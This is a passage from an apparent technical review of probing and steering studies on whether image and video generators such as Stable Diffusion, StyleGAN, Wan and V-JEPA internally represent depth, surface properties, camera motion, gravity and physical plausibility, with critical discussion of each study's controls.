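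The training task explains why the layout comes first. Rearranging the formula for the noisy latent turns the network's noise prediction $\hat{\varepsilon}$ into a prediction of the clean picture:

$$\hat{z}_0 = \frac{z_t - s_t \hat{\varepsilon}}{a_t}$$

At every step, the network has to estimate the finished picture from a corrupted one. Large shapes survive corruption better than small ones, because the noise in each cell is independent and averages out. If the noise is five times as strong as the picture, a single cell reveals almost nothing. Averaging over a block of 16 by 16 cells cuts the noise by a factor of 16, to less than a third of the strength of a shape that fills the block. At high noise, the best estimate is therefore a blurred arrangement of large regions. *Gen4U* (King, Mahendran and colleagues, 2026) reports the same order in Google's video generator Veo 3, whose activations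 encode only general shapes at high noise levels and finer detail as the noise falls.

MiDaS and TRACER are built for clear pictures, so their failure on early steps is limited evidence. The probe on the autoencoder is a better control. It shows that a linear probe can't read depth from the compressed picture, either at step 5 or at the end. The noise-removing network has to extract the layout from the noisy latent and the caption, which are its only inputs. For salient objects, this control rules out the autoencoder only for the early steps. The probe on the autoencoder scores 0.71 at step 15, so by then much of what the probe on the noise-removing network reads could come from the compressed picture.

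### Moving an object

To test whether the network uses these representations, Chen and colleagues shifted the salient object's outline by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and vertically in a picture 512 pixels wide. They then gradually adjusted the activations in the later attention layers during the first five denoising steps until the probe's output matched the shifted outline. They kept the caption and the starting noise the same. If the network builds its picture around this outline, the object should appear in the new place.

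It mostly did. Over 1,855 edits, the object in the new picture overlapped the shifted outline with a median Dice score of 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the object in the original picture, which is the baseline for no intervention. Shifting the depth map in the same way, in all attention layers during the first three steps, reduced the median depth error against the shifted map from 1.02 to 0.63. Editing the outline late in the process had little effect, which fits the early appearance of the layout. A random disturbance would be unlikely to move an object to a chosen place, so these results are good evidence that the network uses the information the probes read.

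However, it is weaker evidence about three-dimensional space, because sliding an outline or a depth map across the picture is a two-dimensional edit. A network that only represented which region stands out would pass the first test. Moving something nearer or farther away is a more direct test. In a few pictures, Chen and colleagues added the depth map of a second object beside the first, then increased its distance. A second object appeared and moved back, sometimes becoming blurred. In one picture it also became smaller, but they had already shrunk it in the edited depth map to respect perspective, so the smaller size did not have to come from the network. They edited these maps by hand and report no scores.

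The labels also limit the result. MiDaS supplied both the depth labels used to fit the probes and the depth estimates used to evaluate the edited pictures. Strictly, then, the network represents MiDaS's depth estimate for the finished picture. These estimates usually agree well enough with what a person sees, but any cue that throws MiDaS off could also distort the test. Editing the state should also change everything that depends on it. When a chair moves, for example, its shadow should move too, but Chen and colleagues did not measure this.

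### Surfaces and light

Depth is one of several *intrinsic images*, which map physical properties of the scene in a picture. Others are the surface normal (the direction a surface faces), albedo (the surface's own colour, regardless of lighting) and shading (how much light reaches the surface). Multiplying albedo by shading approximately reproduces the picture.

Bhattad, McKee and Hoiem (2023), in *StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More*, found an unusually simple way to get such maps out of a generator. StyleGAN is a generative adversarial network, which learns by trying to fool a second network that separates generated pictures from real ones. A list of numbers, $w$, controls what it draws. Bhattad and colleagues searched for a fixed offset $d$ such that

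$$G(w + d) = \text{the depth map of the picture } G(w)$$

A single offset worked for every bedroom the generator could produce, without changing its weights. About 2,000 scenes were enough to find the offset, and 200 were often enough. Other offsets produced surface normals, albedo, shading or the outlines of lamps and pillows.

Dedicated networks guided the search, so agreement with them is weak evidence on its own. StyleGAN's depth maps differed from those of its guide, ZoeDepth, by 0.102 on average, while those of four other dedicated models differed from ZoeDepth's by 0.124 to 0.139. But StyleGAN's offset was chosen to match ZoeDepth, whereas the other models were not tuned to do so. Two other results are harder to explain as imitation of the guiding networks. Bhattad and colleagues searched for albedo and shading separately, yet the product of StyleGAN's two maps matched the image more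 closely than the product of the guiding network's maps. When they changed a scene's lighting, StyleGAN's normals and depth also changed much less than the dedicated networks' estimates.

They also tested whether an offset could make StyleGAN do arbitrary image processing, and no offset made it swap the left and right halves of a picture. This control is fairly easy to pass, because a swap moves everything, while a depth map keeps every object in its place. A harder control would have been to try to produce a meaningless map that lines up with the picture.

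Du, Kolkin and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Models*, extended the search to several families: StyleGAN, the autoregressive generator VQGAN and Stable Diffusion. They used low-rank adapters, small trainable additions to a network's existing weight matrices. If a layer normally computes $Wa$ from its input $a$, the adapted layer computes

$$Wa + W_u W_l a$$

where training changes only $W_u$ and $W_l$. These are narrow matrices, here eight numbers wide, and add between 0.17% and 0.57% to the number of weights. The generator then outputs a map of normals or depth through the same final layers that normally produce the picture. As few as 250 labelled images gave recognisable normals.

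The method recovered all four properties from most of the generators, though depth from the face generators was often poor. It failed most clearly on a StyleGAN that was trained on ImageNet's varied photographs and also produced poor images. Across the three face generators, the average error in the normals fell from 20.0 to 16.9 to 15.3 degrees as image quality improved. Du and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how the generators use this information when producing images, and they did not alter it to find out.

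### How much does the adapter learn by itself?

A linear probe with 1,280 weights can compute little on its own, but an adapter with over a million weights, spread through the network, might learn to estimate normals from whatever useful features it finds. When Du and colleagues attached the same adapters to a Stable Diffusion network with random weights, the results were poor. The adapters therefore depend on something the network learned in training, which could be a representation of surface direction, or features such as edges, textures and object parts from which surface direction is easy to learn.

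Their comparison of methods on real photographs gives some sense of which it is. These are the average errors of the normals recovered from Stable Diffusion, in degrees:

| Labelled images | Linear probe | Adapter | Retraining the whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 29.1 | 27.7 | 34.4 |
| 1,000 | 28.5 | 22.2 | 25.2 |
| 4,000 | 28.5 | 20.3 | 28.0 |
| 16,000 | 28.2 | 21.3 | 27.4 |

With 250 images, the adapter is barely better than the linear probe. Almost all of its advantage comes from further examples, which hardly help the probe. Du and colleagues conclude that the information is spread across many layers, so a probe on one layer misses it. That may be right, and the adapter would need more examples to find the information because it has more weights than the probe. But the adapter could also produce these results by learning part of the task from the labels.

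A comparison with DINOv2 points to the second reading, or at least doesn't favour the first. DINOv2 is an image encoder that learns from unlabelled pictures and can't generate them. With a similar adapter, its error was 19.7 degrees, slightly lower than Stable Diffusion's 20.3. Evidently, a model can learn features that support good estimates of surface normals without learning to generate images.

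In *Marigold*, Ke, Qu and colleagues (2025) retrained the entire noise-removing network of Stable Diffusion to estimate depth. Their method treats a depth map as a grey picture and uses the autoencoder to compress both the depth map and the photograph. The network learns to remove noise from the compressed depth map while also receiving the compressed photograph. To estimate depth for a new photograph, the program starts from noise and generates a matching depth map. Retraining took two and a half days on one graphics card and used about 74,000 computer-generated images of rooms and streets, with no real photographs.

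Marigold works on real photographs. After the standard correction for overall scale, its average error on the indoor photographs of the NYUv2 dataset was 5.5% of the true distance. DPT, an earlier estimator trained on 1.2 million real images with depth, had an error of 9.8%. Marigold did worse than DPT on DIODE, which mixes indoor and outdoor scenes, with an error of 29.8% against 18.2%. Both datasets contain measured distances, so the scores don't depend on another network's estimates.

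Marigold is evidence that a generator is a good starting point for learning depth. It isn't a probe of the original generator, because retraining changed the network. One check by Ke and colleagues suggests that the network learned a good deal from retraining. When they used only the street images, which come from five virtual scenes, the error on indoor photographs was 13.9%, compared with 5.7% when they used only the indoor images. If the generator had already represented depth and only needed an output connected to it, the choice of training images should have mattered less. A generator is also not the best starting point available. Depth Anything v2 starts from DINOv2, trains on 62 million automatically labelled photographs, and has an error of 4.4% on NYUv2 and 6.5% on DIODE.

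The linear probes and StyleGAN's offsets are therefore better evidence than the adapters and Marigold of what image generators represent by themselves. The adapters and Marigold show that these representations can be turned into accurate geometry with few examples, which is useful for building depth estimators.

### Video generators

Video gives a network more evidence about depth than still images do. When a camera moves sideways, nearby objects shift across the frame faster than distant ones, so information about distance helps a model predict the next frames. In *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether several open video generators represent the camera's path and a layout that stays consistent across frames, rather than only separate depth maps.

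They took real videos, added some noise, ran one denoising step with an empty caption, and recorded the activations. From four frames of each clip, a probe then had to predict the position in space of every visible point, measured from the first camera's viewpoint, as well as the depth in each frame and the movement of the camera. One dataset, CO3Dv2, consists of videos that circle a single object. The other, DL3DV, shows large and cluttered scenes. The table gives the average error in the position of the points, after scaling and aligning each scene and multiplying by ten:

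| Probed network | Type | Objects (CO3Dv2) | Scenes (DL3DV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Image encoder, one frame at a time | 0.559 | 2.814 |
| V-JEPA | Video encoder | 0.439 | 1.576 |
| CogVideoX | Video generator | 0.485 | 1.748 |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | Video generator | 0.391 | 1.306 |
| Wan2.1-14B | Video generator | 0.284 | 1.051 |
| Fast3R | Dedicated 3D model | 0.262 | 1.379 |

Fast3R learned from data with known 3D positions. It was slightly better than the Wan generator on single objects and clearly worse on scenes. The reversal has a plausible cause, since Fast3R had trained on CO3D but not on DL3DV. Wan's advantage on scenes may come from the variety of its training videos. Huang and colleagues found something similar in Aether, a version of CogVideoX retrained with 3D objectives, mostly on synthetic scenes from games and simulators. Its error on scenes fell from 1.748 to 1.566, but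 on objects it rose slightly. (Larger models did better in one family and not in another, which belongs with the discussion of future capabilities.)

The probe is much more powerful than those used on Stable Diffusion. It's a small transformer with four blocks, each of which combines information within frames and then across them, so it can do some geometry of its own. DINOv2 shows roughly how much, because it processes each frame separately and the probe has to combine the frames itself. On single objects, DINOv2 was about as good as several video models at depth, with an error of 0.209 compared with 0.151 for Wan and 0.231 for CogVideoX. But it was worse than all of them at placing points in a common space, which suggests that the video models mostly add information about how frames are connected.

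That connection may be less than a 3D representation. Surveyors and older reconstruction software locate a point by matching it across several pictures and triangulating. If a video generator only tracked which patches correspond from one frame to the next, the probe, a four-block transformer, might be able to do much of the triangulation itself. A linear probe would better distinguish this kind of tracking from a 3D representation, as would running the transformer probe on an untrained video network, a test missing from the main comparison. The labels also come from another network, VGGT, but they should be considerably more reliable than the probe's estimates because VGGT received all the frames of each clip and the probe received only four.

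King and colleagues avoid the problem with labels by probing Veo 3 on ScanNet, a collection of indoor videos recorded with a depth sensor. The frozen generator's activations gave an average depth error of 7.5%, compared with 8.4% for the best earlier result from a frozen video model. The probe that turned activations into depth maps had about 23 million weights, so this too is a test of what a capable probe can extract. For camera movement between the first and last frames, Veo 3 had an error of 1.10 and DINOv2 had an error of 1.08. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, found that DINOv2 was far behind every video generator on camera movement. The two studies used different probes, scenes and scores, any of which could explain the disagreement. The advantage of video models over image models therefore depends on how it is measured.

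Huang and colleagues found that geometry was clearest with little noise in the input, and King and colleagues recovered depth best at a noise level of 30%. Both teams fed the networks real videos, in which the scene already exists and noise can only hide it. Stable Diffusion's layout appeared early, at high noise, because the model was generating a new scene and those steps fix the layout. Since the two teams used real videos and didn't change the activations to see whether the output would follow, neither result shows that a video generator uses the geometry when it makes a video.

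### Moving the camera

Hou and Rupprecht (2026), in *Probing into Camera Control of Video Models*, come closer to such a test because they intervene while the network is generating the video. During the first fifth of the denoising process, they repeatedly take the network's current estimate of the clean latent, shift its parts to where they would appear if the camera had moved, and mix the noise back in. The network then completes the remaining steps without intervention. The method requires no training.

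The size of the shift depends on depth. If the camera's sideways movement displaces the scene by a distance $t$, and a point lies at distance $D$, the point moves across the frame by

$$\text{shift} = \frac{t}{D}$$

With $t = 0.1$, a lamp post at distance 1 shifts by 0.1 and a building at distance 4 by 0.025. The post slides across the building and uncovers a strip of wall that the network has to fill in.

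The method reduced the error in the camera's rotation in HunyuanVideo from 2.24 to 1.71, with little loss of picture quality. A rival method that retrained another generator on videos with known camera paths reduced the error more, from 2.23 to 1.37, but lost more quality. The generators can evidently produce camera movements that captions often fail to elicit, and they can turn a crude shift of the latent into a plausible moving shot.

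This is limited evidence that the generator represents depth internally, because the depth map $D$ again came from an outside estimator, MiDaS. When Hou and Rupprecht replaced that map with a constant, so that the edit shifted the lamp post and the building by the same amount, the scores were about as good, although the pictures showed severe dragging. The generator may have been adding some of the correct difference in movement itself, or the scores may be too insensitive to show when it is missing. They describe the guidance as coarse, and the edit changes the network's estimate of the picture, not a representation of depth found in its activations.

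The generators' camera movements also seem to reflect filming habits more than geometry. Horizontal camera commands increased the amount of motion by 111% on average, while vertical ones increased it by 42% and reduced quality slightly more. Real cameras move sideways more often than up and down. When Hou and Rupprecht asked for too large a movement, the generators often cut abruptly to a different view. Geometry would not explain either result in a network with a full model of the scene, though such a network could still have learned from its training videos that these movements are rare.

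### Crooked lines and wrong shadows

If generators represent depth, surfaces and light, their pictures should obey the geometry of real scenes. In 2023 they often didn't. *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!* (Sarkar, Mai and colleagues, 2023) showed that geometry alone could distinguish generated pictures from real photographs. Sarkar and colleagues captioned hundreds of thousands of real photographs and had image generators draw new pictures from the captions. They then used an ordinary classifier to sort the pictures by their pixels, and concentrated on those it got wrong or couldn't classify, so that odd textures would not help identify the generated ones.

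Three further classifiers received only geometric information about each picture instead of its pixels. One received the outlines of objects and their shadows, another the straight lines, and the third an estimate of the direction of perspective at each point. Each classifier's score is the probability that it rates a random generated picture as more likely to be generated than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. Across the test sets, the three scored between 0.72 and 0.97. On indoor pictures where the ordinary classifier scored 0.51, the straight-line classifier scored 0.82. The only generated pictures used in training came from Kandinsky 3, but the classifiers also worked on pictures from DALL-E 3, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion XL.

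Some of this may reflect differences in what the generators draw rather than mistakes in how they draw it, because simple statistics of the shadows and lines were enough to beat chance. But the full classifiers did better, and maps of what influenced them often pointed to real errors. In one picture, two chairs cast shadows as if lit by different light sources. In others, the parallel edges of walls and ceilings did not converge on a common vanishing point, as lines that are parallel in space should in a picture.

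These errors are compatible with the probing results, partly because the probes are coarse. In Stable Diffusion, each cell of the best depth probes covers 32 by 32 pixels. If a 300-pixel edge ends 10 pixels too high, it is off by almost 2 degrees, which is enough to miss its vanishing point but only a third of a cell. Also, depth, normals, albedo and shading are maps that give one value for each place, while a vanishing point or a light source is a constraint that connects distant places. A network could represent plausible shading on each of two chairs without representing the one lamp that should light both. Sarkar and colleagues attributed the errors to this need for close coordination over long distances, and thought that fixing them would take new designs and not just more data.

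Nobody seems to have published a comparable test for the image generators of 2025 and 2026, so it is unclear whether the finding still holds. Recent papers offer only partial evidence. *ControlVP* (2025) presents a tool for correcting vanishing points in generated pictures, but the generators it names, such as Stable Diffusion XL and Kandinsky 3, are from 2022 and 2023. *Refracting Reality* (2025) found that FLUX-dev, a generator from 2024, could not correctly draw a scene as seen through a transparent object. One task in *GenOlympiad* (2026) is to draw a street scene that shows only the front half of a bicycle, with the whole bicycle and its rider reflected in a puddle. GPT-Image-2 failed and Seedream succeeded. One picture from each is too few to estimate an error rate, but a success on this task would be hard to explain if current generators handled each part of a picture separately.

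There are better measurements for recent video generators. Hou and Rupprecht used their method to make the camera circle a scene in videos from five of them, then checked whether the frames were consistent with each other. They used estimated depth to predict later frames from the first. The predictions differed from the actual frames by 0.26 to 0.28, compared with 0.10 for videos of computer-rendered objects filmed along the same path. They also reconstructed the scenes in 3D and compared the reconstructions with the frames, which gave errors of 0.18 to 0.25 for the generators and 0.09 for the rendered objects. The gap probably overstates the generators' mistakes, because each rendered video shows a single object, whereas the generated scenes can contain things that move, and forcing a camera path on a generator may itself cause distortions. A low error can also be misleading if the camera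 moves little, because the frames then have fewer chances to disagree. LTX-2.3 had the lowest error in the 3D reconstruction, but its camera moved relatively little and followed the requested path least well.

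## Do video models represent motion, gravity and physical possibility?

A single frame can show how far away a ball is, but not how fast it is moving. Measuring its speed takes at least two frames and measuring its acceleration takes at least three, so a video model that represents these quantities must combine information over time. Researchers also have more accurate values to test against than they do for depth, because they can make clips in a physics simulator, which supplies every speed and mass exactly, instead of relying on another network's estimates.

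The evidence comes from video generators and video encoders. An encoder such as V-JEPA 2 or VideoMAE learns by filling in hidden parts of a clip, and researchers use its activations, not its output. Encoders are easier to probe because a clip passes through them once, while a generator processes it again at every denoising step.

### Rolling, colliding and flying balls

For *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026), Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues made 600 clips, 200 for each of three scenarios. In the rolling clips, a ball crosses a floor at constant speed. In the collision clips, two balls bounce off each other without losing energy. In the projectile clips, a ball flies through the air under gravity, whose strength varies from clip to clip.

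They tested Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0, three open generators that animate a given first frame. They compressed each clip with the generator's autoencoder, added noise, and ran one denoising step with an empty caption. They fitted penalised linear probes to the activations and tested them on other clips. As a baseline, they fitted the same kind of probe to the network's input, which consists of the noisy latent and the clean first frame.

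At the highest noise level, the noise was about 100 times as strong as the picture. Probes on Wan and CogVideoX could already recover a rolling ball's speed and direction well at that level, while the baseline probes could recover neither. Probes on Open-Sora needed a much cleaner input.

Kneifl and colleagues' conclusion that the networks "add information beyond their input" can't be literally true. The first frame doesn't show which way the ball will roll, so the noisy latent must contain the direction, as thousands of faint traces that a linear probe can't combine. The network combines them into a form that a linear probe can read. This is still a substantial computation, and one would expect it of a network that has to work out the clean clip.

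When the researchers shuffled the labels between clips, the average $R^2$ was −0.056, so the probes weren't just finding patterns in random labels. But the researchers don't report probing an untrained network, which would be a harder baseline to beat than the input because even an untrained transformer mixes information between frames.

### Why gravity is the best test

The height of a ball in flight is

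$$y(t) = y_0 + v_0 t - \tfrac{1}{2} g t^2$$

where $y_0$ is its starting height, $v_0$ its starting speed upwards and $g$ the strength of gravity. One frame gives one height, which fits any value of $g$. Two frames give an average speed, which also fits any $g$, because $v_0$ varies between clips. With three frames a time $\Delta$ apart, both unknowns cancel:

$$y(t+\Delta) - 2y(t) + y(t-\Delta) = -g\Delta^2$$

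Speed is a poor test of what the network computes, because the autoencoder compresses each group of four frames into one latent frame that already contains some of the motion. A ball rolling at 0.1 metres per second moves almost 2 centimetres in four frames. In these clips $g$ is around 0.2 metres per second squared. Gravity therefore shifts the ball by only about 3 millimetres over four frames but by more than a metre over the whole clip, so the network has to compare distant moments to find $g$.

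The scores for Wan bear this out. They are averages over ten layers, with noise about as strong as the picture:

| Quantity | Activations at the object | Input at the object | Activations over the whole frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of a rolling ball | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Gravity | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Launch angle of a projectile | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| Angle between two balls' paths | 0.54 | −0.05 | 0.33 |
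| Total momentum of two balls | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

Most of the score for speed was available from the input, but the network made a large difference for gravity. CogVideoX scored 0.90 for gravity, against 0.21 from the input, and Open-Sora scored 0.61 against 0.30. As the researchers reduced the noise, the network's advantage over the input shrank for speed but did not disappear for gravity. With the cleanest input they measured, the advantage for gravity was at least 0.40 in all three models.

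Probes could predict gravity from the activations at a single latent frame with scores of 0.41 to 0.81, compared with 0.07 to 0.12 from the clean latent for that frame. So attention must have brought in information from the rest of the clip.

However, the probes may be detecting the ball's acceleration rather than gravity. Gravity is the only thing that accelerates the ball in the projectile clips, so a network that represented the ball's acceleration, but not a force acting on everything in the scene, would score just as well. The values of $g$ are also about a fiftieth of the Earth's, so the clips look like slow motion. The results show that the generators track how a path curves. Clips in which one object falls while another accelerates for a different reason would test whether the generators distinguish gravity from other causes of acceleration.

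### Looking at the ball instead of the whole frame

Kneifl and colleagues got their best scores by averaging the activations only over a disk around the ball, which covered 1 to 2% of the tokens. One reason is that averaging over the whole frame shrinks the ball's contribution by a factor of 50 to 100, while the floor and the background still vary from clip to clip.

Total momentum is the exception in the table, and the other two generators show the same pattern. It is the sum of each ball's mass times its velocity, so it describes the two balls together.

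The simulator supplied the ball's position so that the disk could follow it. The disk therefore traced the ball's path, which could itself give the probe a clue. To check, the researchers moved a second disk along a mirror image of the path, where there was no ball. Probes could still read something about direction from this disk, so part of the score may come from the disk's path. But the disk on the ball gave much better scores, and a disk fixed in one place away from the ball gave much worse ones.

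In the collision clips, information also spreads over time. A probe could predict a ball's speed after the collision from latent frames before it, with 51 to 80% of the score it got from the later frames. The earlier speed was a poor guide to the later one, since the two had a correlation of only 0.22. This doesn't mean that the generator foresees the collision, because it processes the whole noisy clip at once and the activations for early frames can draw on what happens later.

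### Reading motion in new scenes

A probe might read speed from a feature specific to one scene, such as how many floorboards the ball crosses. Kneifl and colleagues therefore changed one thing at a time. They replaced the wooden floor with a checkerboard, the ball with a drinks can, or the overhead view with a side view. In the collision scenario, they raised the number of balls from two to five.

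When the researchers applied the probes unchanged, the predictions usually rose and fell with the true values (median correlation 0.896) but matched their actual sizes poorly (median $R^2$ 0.16). For example, when they applied Wan's speed probe to the rolling can, the predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the true speeds but an $R^2$ of −2.27, because the probe ranked the clips well but got the scale wrong.

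The researchers then corrected each probe's scale and offset using ten clips from the new scene, leaving its direction unchanged. The median $R^2$ rose to 0.876 for Wan and 0.905 for CogVideoX, compared with about 0.98 for both in the original scenes. For Open-Sora it was only 0.295, compared with 0.842 in the original scenes. Scores fell most when the camera angle changed. Wan's speed probe, for instance, scored only 0.54 from the side. Whole-frame probes did badly after every change except replacing the ball with a can.

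A high score in one type of scene is weak evidence of a general representation. Open-Sora's results were fairly similar to those of Wan and CogVideoX until the scene changed. For Wan and CogVideoX, the results suggest that roughly the same direction in activation space tracks speed across these scenes. A network could compute with a speed variable whose scale depends on the scene, but it would also need to track the scale. None of the changed scenes involved a projectile, so it is unknown whether the gravity probes transfer.

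### Reversing a rolling ball

To find out whether the generators use what the probes read, Kneifl and colleagues tried to make a ball roll the other way. They fitted a probe for leftward or rightward motion to all the activations at once, without averaging, so that the steering direction had a separate vector for every position in the clip. During the first quarter of the denoising steps, they turned each activation about a quarter of the way towards its vector. They did this for 52 starting noises that normally produced a ball rolling left:

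| | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolled right after steering to the right | 45% | 35% | 31% |
| Rolled right after a caption asked for it, without steering | 30% | 1.7% | 4% |
| Rolled right after steering to the left | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Still rolled left after steering to the left | 77% | 50% | 33% |

The first three rows are good evidence that these activations affect the motion. Steering worked better than prompting, and steering in the opposite direction never sent the ball right. The last row shows that the edits were also destructive, so the state is only partly editable. Steering to the left should have changed nothing, but with Open-Sora two thirds of the balls no longer had a clear leftward path. The ball may have moved vertically, or the video may have been too damaged for the tracking software to follow it.

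The probes that worked in new scenes used averaged activations, which give one vector for direction. But when the researchers added one such vector at every position, the video broke down before the ball turned round. The edit that worked used a separate vector for each position, and may have written in a rough path for the ball to follow. In Brodjian and colleagues' model of drifting discs, a successful edit apparently did something similar by writing a half-finished picture of the next frame. So it isn't clear that the generator has a variable for direction that it uses to draw the ball.

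The researchers could not steer speed, gravity or any other quantity. Their probes for these quantities were good only on averaged activations, and 200 clips were too few to fit a probe with a separate vector for each position. Steering may therefore have failed because they had too little data, not because the generators ignore these quantities. Adding the vector only at the ball's position might work better, but that would require locating the ball in a partly generated video.

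Other work also finds that generators determine motion early. *Training-free steering of video diffusion models for functional object interaction* (2026) identifies attention heads that show, after 15% of the denoising, whether an object will move and in which direction. Its method abandons unpromising starting noises and pushes the latent in the direction of the motion. This doubled HunyuanVideo's score for moving the requested object correctly. As with the camera control described earlier, the push changes the latent itself, so the result shows that motion is easy to influence at this stage but doesn't show how the network represents it.

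### Surprise at impossible events

A world model should capture which events are impossible, as well as the speed and direction of motion in a clip. Developmental psychologists test infants' sense of what is impossible by showing them two similar scenes, only one of which could happen, and checking whether they look longer at the impossible one. In one impossible scene, for example, a ball rolls behind a screen, and when the screen drops, the ball is gone.

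Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, adapted this test for V-JEPA. This model has an encoder, which turns video into activations, and a predictor, which estimates the activations for parts of the video that it can't see. Surprise is the distance between the prediction and what the encoder produces once the next frames arrive:

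$$\text{surprise} = \lVert \text{predicted activations} - \text{actual activations} \rVert$$

The researchers scored the model as correct on a pair of clips if its predictions were less accurate for the impossible one. They didn't train a probe, so the score depends only on the model's own predictions.

V-JEPA was right on 98% of pairs in IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes, but on only 66% in GRASP and 62% in InfLevel. Guessing would be right on 50%. Even the lower scores were significantly better than those of untrained networks. VideoMAE-v2, which predicts pixels, did only slightly better than an untrained network.

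The results varied by type of event. A smaller version of V-JEPA did well when objects vanished, changed shape or jumped from place to place. It did not do significantly better than untrained networks on collisions or on solid objects passing through each other. It beat them on gravity in the GRASP tests but not in the InfLevel tests. These scores are somewhat optimistic because, for each property, the researchers showed the model whichever number of past frames worked best.

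Later tests cast doubt on whether the violation causes the surprise. In *IntPhys 2* (2025), V-JEPA's surprise was no higher when a ball failed to reappear after a long time behind a screen than when it did reappear. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) found that surprise rose and fell similarly in possible and impossible clips, so small random differences could decide which had the higher average. Averaging over a whole scene can also mix surprise at the violation with surprise at something else, as *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) points out. Noise can't easily explain a score of 98% on matched pairs, but the score only shows that V-JEPA's predictions go wrong when simple objects do certain strange things.

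### Running a generator backwards

A generator offers no equivalent measure of surprise because it doesn't predict what comes next in a given clip. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath et al., 2026) instead looks for signs of physical plausibility in the activations of the generators Wan-1.3B, CogVideoX-2B and LTX-2B.

They wanted to see the states that the generator would pass through while producing a given clip. With a fixed method of removing noise, each finished clip comes from one particular starting noise along one particular path. Adding random noise to the clip, as Kneifl and colleagues did, probably produces a state that isn't on that path.

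Esmati and colleagues recovered the path by running the generator in reverse. Let $s$ run from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished clip. At each point, the network gives a velocity $v$, the direction in which the latent should change. Normal generation takes small steps of size $h$ along it:

$$z_{s+h} = z_s + h\,v(z_s, s)$$

To go backwards exactly, one would need the velocity at the earlier point, which isn't known yet. The researchers used the velocity at the later point instead:

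$$z_{s-h} \approx z_s - h\,v(z_s, s)$$

The resulting error shrinks roughly in proportion to the step size. With 100 steps, running the generator forwards from the recovered noise reproduced the clip with only minor flaws.

Linear probes on the denoising network's activations classified individual clips as possible or impossible. Averaged over IntPhys and InfLevel, their accuracy was 81.27% for Wan-1.3B, and 88.9% in its best layer. Probes on the autoencoder latent did no better than chance. Because that latent contains the whole clip, including the impossible event, the comparison shows only that the denoising network makes the difference between possible and impossible clips linearly readable, which the autoencoder does not.

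Using 20 steps instead of 100 lowered Wan's accuracy from 82% to 57%, although the reconstructed video still looked good. A more accurate way of taking the 20 steps recovered some of the loss. Esmati and colleagues conclude that the physical information belongs to the exact path the generator would follow.

It seems more likely that errors from coarse steps mask the difference between the possible and impossible clips in a pair, which are almost identical. A ball's speed is a much larger signal, which would explain why Kneifl and colleagues could read it from clips with random noise added. The probes may also detect how unusual a clip is for the generator, which would let them tell the two clips in a pair apart even if the network represents no physical rule.

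The researchers also tested which layers matter most for generating a video. They added noise to the output of one layer at a time throughout generation, then used the probes to judge the finished video's plausibility. In Wan, noise had the largest effect in roughly the fourth to sixth layers, while plausibility was easiest to read around the twenty-third of 30. CogVideoX was also most sensitive in its first few layers, and LTX in both its early and late ones. In all three models, plausibility was easiest to read in the middle layers or somewhat later.

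This mismatch also suggests that the layer where a probe works best may not be the layer where the network computes the property. But it doesn't show that the early layers compute the physics, because damage there passes through every later layer and would probably harm any property of the video. A better test would compare how much the damage reduces physical plausibility with how much it harms an unrelated property, such as colour.

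### Do encoders or generators represent plausibility better?

Esmati and colleagues found that all three generators beat the encoders they tested. One version of V-JEPA 2 scored 71.36%, ten points below Wan. Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, where V-JEPA and VideoMAE generally outperformed the generator LTX-Video.

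Most of the disagreement disappears when the probes are the same. Punzo and colleagues used linear probes on averaged activations and also attentive probes, small networks with attention that can compare different places and moments. They tested them on IntPhys 2, which has more realistic scenes than IntPhys, and on MVP, which consists of pairs of very similar videos. To score on IntPhys 2, a probe has to rate both possible clips in a set of four above both impossible ones, which guessing achieves about 17% of the time. On MVP, it has to classify both videos in a pair correctly, which guessing achieves 25% of the time. These are the percentages correct in each model's best layer:

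| Model | IntPhys 2, linear | IntPhys 2, attentive | MVP, linear | MVP, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4 | 64.7 | 47.5 | 95.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6 | 66.0 | 47.9 | 94.4 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 36.6 | 58.8 | 43.2 | 92.5 |
| VideoMAE | 31.4 | 73.9 | 35.8 | 91.9 |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 51.0 | 58.8 | 36.0 | 89.9 |
| LTX-Video | 49.7 | 48.4 | 50.2 | 83.0 |

With linear probes, LTX-Video ranks first on MVP and nearly first on IntPhys 2, but it falls behind with more powerful probes. With attentive probes, it ranks last on both benchmarks. On MVP, probes with hidden layers scored 68.6% on LTX-Video and 71.9 to 87.7% on the three V-JEPA models. When Esmati and colleagues ran their own IntPhys 2 test, again with linear probes, generators and encoders scored about the same, at roughly 55 to 68% per clip. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) separately tested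 a linear probe on V-JEPA 2, which also scored about 58%.

The large gap between V-JEPA 2 and the generators in Esmati and colleagues' main result may come from averaging over layers. In V-JEPA 2, plausibility is barely readable in roughly the first third of the layers. If a third of the layers score 50% and the rest 85%, the average is 73%, which is close to their figure for V-JEPA 2. In the generators, only the first layer or two are that weak. Their result therefore reflects how many layers make plausibility readable more than how well the best layer does.

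LTX-Video's score on IntPhys 2 was slightly lower with an attentive probe than with a linear one. A more powerful probe should do at least as well if it has enough examples, so the 604 clips that Punzo and colleagues used for training may have been too few. They tested on 51 sets of clips, so each set counts for about 2 points, and V-JEPA 2's score varied by almost 12 points between runs. Neither study shows that one kind of training produces a better representation of what is physically possible.

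Punzo and colleagues' most useful result may come from their test with shuffled frames. On MVP, putting the frames in random order lowered the attentive probes' scores by 14 to 49 points, so those probes depended on the order of events. On IntPhys 2, shuffling did not change V-JEPA 2.1's score with either a linear or an attentive probe, so those probes can't have relied on an object's path through time.

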